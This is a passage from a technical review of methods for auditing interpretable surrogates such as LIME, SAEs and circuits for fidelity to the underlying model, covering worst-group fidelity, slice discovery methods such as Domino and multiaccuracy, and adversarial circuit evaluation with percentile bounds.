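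Worst-group fidelity still limits the distortion. For yes-or-no predictions, a group's mean signed residual cannot exceed its disagreement rate. If the worse of two groups has 98% fidelity, the surrogate can shift the parity gap by at most 2 + 2 = 4 points. If only the average fidelity is known to be 98%, the gap could shift by 20 points, because all the disagreements could be in the same direction and fall in a group that makes up 10% of the data.

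Readers are unlikely to notice such a distortion without help. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment by Lünich and Keller in which students judged simplified decision trees to be fairer than explanations of complex models, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

The effect on decisions is harder to establish. Balagopalan and colleagues used a user study about beer reviews to simulate an admissions officer who sees a network's prediction about an applicant and an explanation of it. When the network is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the network is wrong, the officer does slightly better with a poor explanation (68% against 65%) because it makes the officer suspicious. Under these assumptions, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences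 in decision accuracy between men and women.

The differences are small, however. Good explanations add at most 2.8 points to the officer's accuracy, so a 20-point fidelity gap would lower the officer's accuracy for a group by about half a point. Balagopalan and colleagues estimate that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among the 60,000 people who apply to American law schools in a typical year, and they stress that only studies with real users could confirm this.

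### Why gaps arise

Dai and colleagues also found disparities, although they measured different things, when they compared six explanation methods on three datasets. For neural networks, they measured fidelity by adding a little noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and recording how much the model's prediction changed. A large change means the explanation missed something important. They also measured how stable, consistent and short the explanations were.

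Of the 162 comparisons between groups, 30 were significant at the 5% level. Each comparison used five averages from each group, and chance alone would have produced about five significant results. The excess suggests that some disparities are real. But the five trials used random splits of the same dataset, so an accidental difference between groups could recur in every trial. In the noise test, seven of the 11 significant disparities involved neural networks and four involved logistic regressions.

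SHAP had fidelity disparities most often in this study, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues found none when SHAP used all features. These findings are compatible because SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output but can still rank the wrong features first, and can do so more often for one group than another. An auditor who needs to trust the content of an explanation therefore has to test more than whether the explanation's output matches the model's.

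A group may also have a low score only because its members are harder cases. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, largely removed this possibility by using pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. They tested six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models. All six could show significant gender differences in how faithful, robust and simple the explanations were. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the explanation methods.

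In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes by simulating data in which they controlled the differences between groups. Each dataset had 20,000 people, two groups, two other variables and a yes-or-no outcome. They changed one property of the data at a time, trained a logistic regression and a neural network on the data, and explained both models with LIME.

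Varying the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% had little effect on the gap between groups, which never exceeded 1.6 points. The gap reached 4.5 points when the training data lacked part of that group's range on one variable. The largest gap, 27.6 points, came from concept shift, where the same variable affects the outcome differently in different groups. In the most extreme version, a variable that made a positive outcome more likely in one group made it less likely in the other, and the effect was three times as strong. The gap was this large when the network was not given each person's group, and 5.9 points when it was.

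On the real Adult dataset, Mhasawade and colleagues found a fidelity gap between the sexes of 7.8 points for a network given each person's sex and 6.7 points for one that was not. In the simulation, the difference between the two networks was large and in the opposite direction. A fidelity gap alone therefore doesn't show what caused it.

Unfairness in the original model may also contribute to the gaps, which were largest on Adult and LSAC, where the models treated groups most differently. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by retraining the LSAC network to keep a second model, the adversary, from guessing a student's race from the network's predictions. The network's parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points. For a tree surrogate, the mean agreement gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in AUROC rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points. When they reduced the network's parity gap to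 about 1 point, the network predicted that over 99% of students would pass. A surrogate that always predicts a pass would match such a network almost perfectly, so a small fidelity gap would no longer be informative.

Several of these results have a simpler explanation. A surrogate has a fixed form, such as a straight line or a few splits, which may fit the network's behavior better in some regions of the data than in others. A group concentrated in a region where the fit is poor gets a low score, whatever its size. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate of a network trained on Californian housing data had a fidelity score of about 0.65 on ordinary and high-income districts, but only 0.289 on the lowest-income districts, where the network's behavior was highly nonlinear.

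### Training for the worst group

Once an audit reveals a gap, developers can try to train a better surrogate, but closing the gap is the wrong goal. A surrogate with 90% fidelity for both men and women has no gap, but it is worse for both groups than one with 99% fidelity for men and 93% for women. Balagopalan and colleagues expect a similar trade-off between equality and overall fidelity in practice, and suggest that choosing the surrogate with the highest worst-group fidelity may be better.

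Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) builds this aim into training. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss in any group:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (mean loss in g).

The algorithm gives each group a weight and alternates between two steps. First, it multiplies each weight by exp(γ × the group's current loss), where γ is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Then it updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. With γ = 1, the weights become 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. The third group's weight keeps growing until its loss is no longer the highest.

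Group DRO failed at first for the large networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained. Such networks can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups and the group weights make little difference. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. When they stopped training early, before the network had fitted every example, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was about 3 points lower with group DRO.

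Readable surrogates seldom have this problem. A tree with 15 internal nodes cannot fit everything, so weights would change what it learns from the start. But using more splits for one group would leave fewer for the others, and fidelity would probably fall for the groups the tree had fit better.

LIME cannot supply the group labels that group DRO needs, because it trains on altered copies of an input, and a copy has no known sex or race. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore used Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels during training. It trains a model in the ordinary way, collects the examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a second model on

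λ × (sum of losses on those examples) + (sum of losses on all others),

where λ is greater than 1. In LIME's case, an example counts as wrong if the linear model and the original model fall on different sides of the 0.5 threshold. The method assumes that examples from badly served groups are common among the errors.

For neural networks, this version of LIME had smaller AUROC gaps on three of the four datasets and made no difference on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on Adult was significant, and only at the 10% level. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

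For trees, they tried a simpler remedy and duplicated examples from smaller groups until all groups were equally common in the training data. This did not reduce the gaps consistently. On MIMIC, it seemed to help for the network but substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression. One reason may be that the worst-served group was often the largest, so the method gave extra weight to groups that were already better served. That cannot explain the failure on MIMIC, where women were both the smaller and the worse-served group. Another possible reason, suggested by the simulations of Mhasawade and colleagues, is that a shortage of examples did little to cause the gaps.

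### Evidence from distillation

Research on distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, offers more evidence about what happens to small groups when one model imitates another. Fitting a surrogate works the same way, except that the surrogate must be readable.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, compared distilled students with the same models trained directly on the true labels:

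| Data | Change in average accuracy | Change for the worst-served |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of image) | +0.4 | −2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | +1.9 | +3.3 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 with many rare classes | +2.2 | −1.5 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes | +1.9 | +4.4 (worst class) |
| Adult | +3.1 | −5.9 (Asian men), −2.4 (Black women) |

*Changes are in percentage points. Teacher and student had the same design in the image experiments.*

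In three of the five cases, the average improved while results for some groups got worse. The CIFAR-10 case shows that rarity alone was not enough to cause harm. Lukasik and colleagues traced the worse results on the rare-class version of CIFAR-100 to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong. The student learned the teacher's mistakes and often did worse than the teacher.

These figures measure accuracy against the true labels, not fidelity to the teacher, so the comparison with the teacher is more relevant to an audit. If a teacher classifies 50% of a group correctly and its student only 40%, the two must disagree on at least 10% of that group.

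In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024) found that student models distilled from several teachers could do badly on the worst group even after the teachers' biases had been corrected. They attribute this to the students' smaller size, since the disparity shrank when students were as large as their teachers. Interpretable surrogates are usually much smaller than these students.

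Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, applied group DRO to distillation, with each class as a group. In one version, they computed the group losses from the teacher's predictions on held-out examples, without true labels. A developer could train a surrogate for worst-group fidelity in the same way. The distilled students reached higher worst-class accuracy than the teacher and than students trained with earlier methods. But the experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show that the students agreed more closely with the teacher on its worst class.

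### Sparse autoencoders for rare concepts

For language models, the groups may be subjects or languages, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can easily neglect rare ones. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cite an estimate that an SAE might need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Instead of training an SAE that large, they propose fine-tuning an existing one on text about one subject.

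For physics, they started with a sample of 9,200 tokens and used a search system to find 13.9 million tokens of similar web text. They fine-tuned an SAE for Gemma-2B, a small language model, on this text and inserted its reconstructions into the model. The model predicted physics papers better with this SAE than with one fine-tuned on general web text at the same sparsity. The advantage also held on physics questions and instructions. These scores come from running the model with the SAE in place, so they are a loss-based measure of fidelity for one named group.

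Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective to tilted risk:

(1/t) × log(mean of exp(t × loss)).

Tilted risk approaches the average loss as t approaches zero, and the highest loss of any single example as t grows. If nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1, the average is 0.19, while tilted risk is 0.24 for t = 1, 0.77 for t = 10 and 0.98 for t = 100. Unlike group DRO, the method needs no group labels, but it also gives high weight to isolated examples that are merely noisy.

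With a large t, the SAEs detected more rare concepts, and the language model's predictions with the SAE inserted stayed about as good. But the features were less precise for controlling the model's behavior. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish such changes to the training text and the objective from improvements in how accurately an SAE encodes a given activation.

In their best-known result, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender alone. They then used SAEs to find and remove features related to gender. Specialized SAEs raised the classifier's worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. These SAEs had been trained with the ordinary average loss, so the gain did not come from tilted risk. The gain also doesn't measure worst-group fidelity, because the edited classifier was scored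 against people's true professions rather than the original classifier's predictions.

The physics experiment is closer to what an auditor needs, but Muhamed and colleagues had to choose physics and supply the sample that started the search. Their method can improve an SAE only on subjects that someone has already named.

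## The case for searching automatically for slices

A surrogate can fail on a combination of named groups while each group looks fine on its own. Suppose an audit set contains equal numbers of patients in four cells, with these fidelities:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 80% |
| Men | 80% | 100% |

Fidelity is 90% overall and for each of women, men, younger patients and older patients. An auditor who compares all four group scores will find no gap, even though the surrogate mispredicts the network's output for one in five older women.

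Additive surrogates can hide such failures. Suppose a network predicts an average risk of 30% for older women and younger men, and 10% for older men and younger women. An additive model with one term for age group and one for sex cannot represent this pattern. If the four groups are the same size, its least-squares fit predicts 20% for everyone. The mean signed residual is then +10 points in two groups and −10 in the other two, so it averages to zero for each sex and each age group. Least-squares fitting makes these averages zero on the training data whatever the network predicts, so checking them one attribute at a time cannot reveal the missing interaction.

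The number of groups grows quickly if an auditor lists every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 groups with one condition, 180 with two and 59,048 in total. Many of the longer combinations would contain too few inputs to measure.

Other failures occur in groups that nobody has labelled. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs partly by the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. These classifiers often make mistakes on patients without a drain, and hospitals may not record which X-rays show one.

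Supporters of automatic search want an algorithm to find the slices where the surrogate and the network disagree most often, and a person to describe those slices afterwards. This approach suits surrogates well because the network's own outputs serve as the reference answers.

### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. The first embeds each input, turning it into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs, they used CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space and was trained on 400 million captioned images.

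The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the inputs as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the classifier's predictions. The algorithm adjusts the clusters to maximize

sum over inputs i of log [sum over clusters j of P(j) × P(embedding of i | j) × P(label of i | j)^γ × P(prediction for i | j)^γ].

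The embedding term groups similar inputs. The label and prediction terms group inputs on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake, such as false alarms. The exponent γ on the label and prediction terms sets their weight relative to the embedding term, and Eyuboglu and colleagues chose 10. Suppose 80% of a cluster's inputs are labeled "bird" and 20% are labeled "no bird". The label term is then 4 times as large for a new bird as for a new non-bird, and the tenth power raises that ratio to about a million.

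Domino gives the error heavy weight because an embedding contains over a hundred numbers. When Eyuboglu and colleagues appended each input's loss to its embedding and ran ordinary clustering, they often failed to find the bad slices, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss. Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps the ones where the labels and predictions differ most.

The third step describes each cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, which leaves whatever sets the cluster apart from that class. It then returns the best-matching phrase from a list of thousands.

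To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted three kinds of slice in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. A rare slice was a subclass that made up 1–10% of its class. A correlation slice came from training data in which the label was correlated with another attribute, so that the model failed on examples where the correlation did not hold. In a noisy-label slice, up to 30% of the training labels were wrong. They kept 1,235 cases in which the trained model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower in the planted slice than outside it.

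Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description matched the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy-label slices.

These results show that automatic search can work, but that finding no alarming slices is weak evidence that a surrogate is good. Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. However, noisy-label slices should rarely arise in a surrogate trained on the network's own outputs, because nobody labels those outputs by hand.

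A much simpler method did better on correlation slices in photographs. It groups inputs by true label and prediction, and treats each combination as a slice. For a surrogate, the equivalent is to group inputs by the network's output and the surrogate's output, which an auditor can do in minutes before trying anything more elaborate.

### Searching for compact regions

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how closely the members of a slice resemble each other. The method embeds the inputs and links each one to its k nearest neighbors. The manifold compactness of a set is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. It ranges from zero, when no member has a neighbor in the set, to k, when all the neighbors of every member belong to it.

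Their algorithm gives each input a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximizes

sum over i of w_i × loss_i + λ × sum over i and j of w_i × w_j × q_ij,

while keeping the sum of the weights below a chosen share of the number of inputs. The inputs with the largest weights form the slice. A larger λ favors resemblance over high loss. To find a second slice, the user removes the first and runs the algorithm again.

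Yu and colleagues compared their method with Domino on 886 public test cases with planted slices. They took the ten inputs that each method placed most firmly in its slice and counted how many belonged to the planted one. For their method, the share was 47% for correlation slices and 61% for both rare and noisy-label slices, compared with 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino. Their method also had the highest compactness, but this is less impressive because the algorithm maximizes compactness. The top-ten measure ignores the rest of the slice, so *CB-SLICE* (2026), which still uses Domino as a baseline, adds a measure of how well the whole slice matches.

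The method also found a familiar failure in a hair-color classifier. Among photographs of blond people, it returned a slice in which the sampled faces were all men. The classifier was right on 34% of that slice, compared with 76% of all photographs of blond people. When Yu and colleagues instead took the photographs with the highest loss, they saw no common pattern.

Yu and colleagues also tried the method on online comments. A classifier detected 61% of all toxic comments but only 25% of those in the slice the method found. They used ChatGPT to compare ten comments from the slice with ten other toxic comments, then checked its answer by reading the comments. Most comments in the slice were positive about minority groups, so the classifier seemed to treat praise for minorities as a sign that a comment was harmless.

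Yu and colleagues' algorithm needs only one number per input, which is its main advantage for auditing a surrogate. That number can be any loss, so an auditor of a language model can use the KL divergence between the network and the surrogate. Domino instead takes a label and a prediction from a short list of classes.

### Training a second model to predict the mistakes

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) search for errors without clustering. They train a second model, the auditor, to predict the first model's residual, its prediction f(x) minus the true label y(x). If the auditor can predict the residual on new data, the first model's mistakes follow a pattern.

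Formally, f is multiaccurate for a collection C of test functions, each with values between −1 and 1, if

mean of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α for every c in C.

If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and C also contains −c, the condition limits the group's average residual in both directions. For example, C can include every combination of up to four attributes, so the condition covers intersections that nobody listed. Nobody has to check the combinations one by one, because the auditor model learns a function h from a sample of residuals, and f passes if the mean of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) is at most α.

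Kim and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that identified people's sex from photographs. It misclassified 9.9% of people in a balanced test set, but 21.6% of the women and 39.8% of the dark-skinned women. The auditor model, a ridge regression, learned from 855 photographs without labels for race or skin color. In the first round, its three highest scores went to women, both Black and white. Kim and colleagues used these scores to correct the classifier, and in the second round the highest scores all went to dark-skinned women. After five rounds, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 12.5%.

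To audit a surrogate g of a network f, an auditor would train the second model to predict the signed residual, g(x) − f(x). Signed residuals can cancel within a group, so an auditor who wants to find all disagreements should also train a model to predict whether f and g differ.

The corrections are less useful for surrogates than for classifiers. On an income-prediction task, Kim and colleagues' procedure ran for 50 rounds and fitted decision trees up to five levels deep to the residual. A surrogate with dozens of such trees attached would no longer be readable. Additions may be less of a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because each one is another set of features. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE to predict what the first fails to reconstruct in one subject area, then adds the two outputs, but a person chooses the subject area.

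Kim and colleagues also warn that a flexible auditor model will eventually learn noise. Their theoretical version uses a fresh sample in every round, which is expensive when people must label the sample. For a surrogate, fresh samples require only computing time.

### Searches on the differences between two models

No published study appears to run slice discovery on the disagreements between a network and an interpretable surrogate, though *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging regions where a surrogate of the whole model is unreliable. *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (2021) uses a related search to find groups of inputs that can share one simple model, but it does this to build surrogates rather than to audit existing ones.

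The closest work on tabular data, *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023), compares two classifiers. It labels each input 1 if the classifiers disagree and 0 if they agree, then trains a decision tree on these labels. Each branch that predicts disagreement becomes a rule, such as a salary above some amount combined with a range of ages. The rules are already in words, so the method needs no separate description step.

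Rida and colleagues compared a random forest with a version retrained on additional data that they had altered in one of three ways. Precision in the table is the share of inputs covered by the rules on which the models really disagree, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover:

| Alteration | Overall disagreement | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | about 5% | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |
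| Shuffled values | about 46% | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Large fixed shift | about 13% | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |

*Averages over ten runs on one real dataset, with at least 1% of the samples behind each rule. The overall rates follow from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.*

Precision is informative only when compared with the overall disagreement rate. With shuffled values, the rules were hardly better than picking inputs at random. The rules for small noise covered only a quarter of the disagreements, but disagreement was about ten times as common among the inputs they matched as overall. Someone auditing a surrogate might well find the same mixture of one or two real slices and many scattered disagreements.

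*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) resembles a surrogate audit in another respect, because it compares a network with a compressed copy. Its method collects the inputs on which the two diverge and passes them to a human expert, without needing labels for race or sex. But it lists the inputs individually, so the expert has to find what they share.

The nearest method for language models is *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), which compares two models. It represents each word in a text by 768 numbers for its meaning in context and two for the probabilities that the models gave it. It then trains an SAE on these lists and treats the words that most strongly activate each feature as a slice. The SAE is a search tool and is not part of either model. Like Eyuboglu and colleagues, Tjuatja and Neubig worried that the error information would get lost among the other numbers, so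 they scaled up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the list's total magnitude.

Tjuatja and Neubig kept a slice only if the models' probabilities clearly differed within it, and had a language model name it. Two of the models they compared, Llama-7B and OLMo-7B, had almost the same average score on about 80 million words (per-word perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80). The search still found differences between models with such similar averages, for example in how well they predicted certain formatting or grammatical constructions. But Tjuatja and Neubig chose and judged the slices on the same words, so some of the differences may be smaller in new text.

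### A procedure for surrogates

The procedure proposed here adapts the methods above to surrogates. The example uses a language model with an SAE inserted at one layer, and only 16 short texts so that every step is easy to check. A real audit would need far more texts.

First, the auditor collects texts and assigns half of them at random to the search and half to a later check. No one needs to label them. The auditor runs the original model and the model with the SAE on the first eight texts and averages the KL divergence over the positions in each text. A separate embedding model then supplies each text's two nearest neighbors:

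| Text | KL divergence (bits) | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bread recipe | 1.9 | 2, 3 |
| 2. Soup recipe | 1.7 | 1, 3 |
| 3. Pancake recipe | 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| 4. Football report | 2.2 | 5, 6 |
| 5. Election report | 0.2 | 4, 6 |
| 6. Weather report | 0.1 | 4, 5 |
| 7. Love poem | 0.3 | 8, 6 |
| 8. Song lyrics | 0.1 | 7, 6 |

The auditor then searches for a slice of three texts using Yu and colleagues' objective, with KL divergence as the loss and λ = 0.25. The three texts with the highest divergence are the football report, the bread recipe and the soup recipe. Their divergences total 5.8 bits and they have two links, one in each direction between the recipes, so they score 5.8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.3. The three recipes have a lower total divergence (5.1 bits) but six links, so they score 5.1 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.6 and the search selects them. The three news reports also have six links but score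 only 4.0.

The auditor, or a language model, now reads the three winning texts next to the other five and writes a description that someone could apply to new texts, such as "gives cooking instructions". The average divergence is 1.7 bits on the recipes and 0.58 bits on the rest.

Finally, the auditor applies the description to the eight held-out texts. Suppose three are recipes, with divergences of 1.6, 0.4 and 1.3 bits, and the other five average 0.4 bits. The auditor should report the recipes' average of 1.1 bits instead of the 1.7 bits from the first half, because the search tends to select texts that scored badly by chance. Recipes still look worse than other texts, but three texts are too few to be sure. Even a description that fits every text in a slice may not identify where the surrogate fails, a problem that *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examined with human users.

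The loss, KL divergence, has no upper limit, so one text with an extreme divergence can outweigh any amount of resemblance. If the divergence on the football report had been 9 bits, the set containing it and two recipes would have scored 13.1 and ranked first. Capping the divergence or replacing it with its rank would prevent this.

To apply Domino to a surrogate of a yes-or-no classifier, the auditor only has to replace the label with the network's output and the prediction with the surrogate's output. However, Domino ranks clusters by how much the overall distributions of labels and predictions differ, and opposite disagreements cancel in that comparison, just as they do in signed residuals. The auditor should rank clusters by disagreement rate instead.

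Domino's label and prediction terms are impractical for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to avoid this problem. Its version of the mixture model, for text classifiers, replaces the label with a continuous error, which is the difference between the correct answer, written as ones and zeros, and the predicted probabilities. Hua and colleagues found this version easier to tune than Domino. An auditor could replace that error with the difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities, or with a single number such as the KL divergence.

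With tabular data, an auditor can skip the embedding and fit a shallow tree to the disagreements, as Rida and colleagues did. The tree's inputs should include recorded attributes the network never received, such as sex, because these may describe a slice most clearly. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) notes that one established method of searching for unusual subgroups describes them only by attributes the classifier does not use.

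### Choosing an embedding

A search can only group inputs by properties that the embedding represents. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, using the trained classifier's own activations as the embedding scored nearly 15 percentage points lower on the top-ten measure than using CLIP. The activations compared better with CLIP on correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a misleading cue has to represent it. Kim and colleagues also got their best results for dark-skinned women with a separate model's representation of the photographs, although the classifier's own layers did nearly as well.

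The choice of which representation to search matters even more for an SAE. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, a search among its features may be unable to group the inputs that contain the concept, and these could be the inputs where the SAE fails. The original activations don't have this problem, and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that a linear function of them could predict about half of the SAE's reconstruction error and more than 90% of the error's size. It also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error in the same contexts.

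SAE errors are far from random, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find slices. But a predictable error may not belong to a slice that a person can describe, and a large reconstruction error may have little effect on the model's output. An auditor could run the search once with the original activations and once with an independent embedding. Each additional search makes it more likely that some slice will look bad by chance, which makes the second half of the audit set more important.

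### Labeling a slice with few annotations

In the example, someone has to decide which of the remaining texts are recipes. With thousands of texts, this could become the most time-consuming part of the audit. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this work in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. An annotator confirms whether a few examples belong to a slice, and a classifier learns to recognize the rest. The classifier repeatedly selects the next example for the annotator, usually one whose classification is least certain.

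They tested this on a collection of online comments used to train toxicity detectors. Some slices consisted of comments about women or Christians, and others depended on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad". The classifiers received either the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, or the features of an SAE trained on it. A few hundred annotations were enough to recognize the slices about identity with high accuracy. For some of the slices based on reactions, accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 annotations.

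For the "disagree" slice, the best results were:

| Slice classifier | Input | Accuracy | Annotations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Activations | 85.8% | 250 |
| Neural network | SAE features | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Linear classifier | Activations | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Linear classifier | SAE features | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best classifier needed only 2% of the 12,504 available annotations. With SAE features, the linear classifier reached a higher accuracy using less than a third of the annotations, but the neural network did better without SAE features. Zhang and colleagues say the neural network needed careful tuning and the linear classifier almost none. The comparison between SAE features and activations is imperfect because the activations came from the second-to-last layer and the SAE from the last.

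Accuracy can also overstate how well a slice classifier works. If a slice contains 20% of the comments, a classifier that puts nothing in it is 80% accurate. And since people had defined these slices beforehand, the experiment shows how little effort an auditor needs to mark out a slice that somebody has already noticed, not that the method would find a new one.

A search also cannot find a slice that is missing from the audit set. If the 16 texts had included no recipes, no method, including Domino, could have found the failure on recipes. *GH-ESD* (2025) identifies this dependence on data coverage as a basic limit of slice discovery and suggests that subject experts help propose what to look for. An auditor of a surrogate can also create or collect unfamiliar inputs, because running the network on them produces the reference outputs.

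## The case for testing the worst inputs and shifted data

Supporters of worst-case testing want safety audits to report the largest disagreements an auditor can find between a surrogate and its model. A clinic that consults a decision tree a few hundred times a year can tolerate an occasional misleading answer, but when a developer uses a circuit to argue that a language model will never do something dangerous, a single input on which the circuit and the model differ may defeat the argument. Supporters also want tests on inputs unlike those used to fit the surrogate, because group scores and slice searches cannot reveal a failure that the audit set does not contain.

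### Three circuits and a million pairs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this idea to three published circuits, each for a different task. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with the correct name, here "Tiffany". In the greater-than task, the same model completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. In the docstring task, a four-layer model names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

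Instead of replacing everything outside the circuit with average values, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used resample ablation. They ran the network on a second, "corrupted" input built from a similar template, and took the contributions from outside the circuit from that run. They combined 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones for each task and computed the KL divergence between network and circuit for all million pairs:

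| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso then read the ten worst pairs for each task. In the IOI pairs, the object was a kiss four times and a necklace twice. When they grouped all the IOI pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace" in the highest percentiles. They suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears.

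The ten pairs alone are weak evidence for this. The other four, including the worst of all, involved a basketball, and one sentence about Erica and Justin appeared in four of the ten. All ten pairs fit a different description, in which a man gives something to a woman and the corrupted input mentions only men.

Later work supports the more general idea that the object matters. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied 137 sentences on which GPT-2 small names the wrong person. The published circuit gives the right name on these sentences, and it reproduces the mistakes only when some omitted attention heads are restored. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the information that the restored heads take from the object with information from the word "snack". The extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 sentences. Components outside the published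 circuit therefore respond to the object, although this experiment does not single out romance.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with parameters named "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", a name that did not appear in the clean input.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst pairs, its most likely number was the same as the network's. The divergence was largest when few completions were valid for the clean year, as with 94, and almost all were valid for the corrupted year.

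### Bounding a percentile

The maximum tends to grow with sample size. For the IOI circuit, the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles are 9.25, 10.81 and 12.25, so a sample ten times as large should have a maximum about 1.5 higher. Audits of different sizes can therefore be compared on percentiles but not on maxima, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many samples an auditor needs to bound a percentile.

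The auditor draws n independent inputs and sorts their divergences from lowest to highest. To bound the percentile p, written as a fraction, the auditor takes the value at position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least that many of the inputs fall below the true percentile. Each input does so with probability p, so

probability that the bound holds = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1).

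For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 and 1,049 samples, the position is 1,044, which is the sixth-highest value. About ten of the 1,049 inputs should belong to the worst 1%. The bound fails only if five or fewer do, and the chance of that is about 5%. Other choices need different numbers of samples:

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin ε | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
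| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

With 59 samples, the bound is the highest sampled value. A smaller margin gives a bound closer to the true percentile but requires more data.

The method depends only on the order of the values, so unlike the certificate for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it needs no cap or smoothing. But a bound on the 99th percentile does not limit how bad the remaining 1% can be.

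The samples must also be independent, which isn't true of a million pairs made from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, which gives 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. The bound applies only to the kind of input sampled. The IOI sentences mention only eight objects, and the two researchers ask what would happen if Mary planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

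### How much of the tail comes from the ablation

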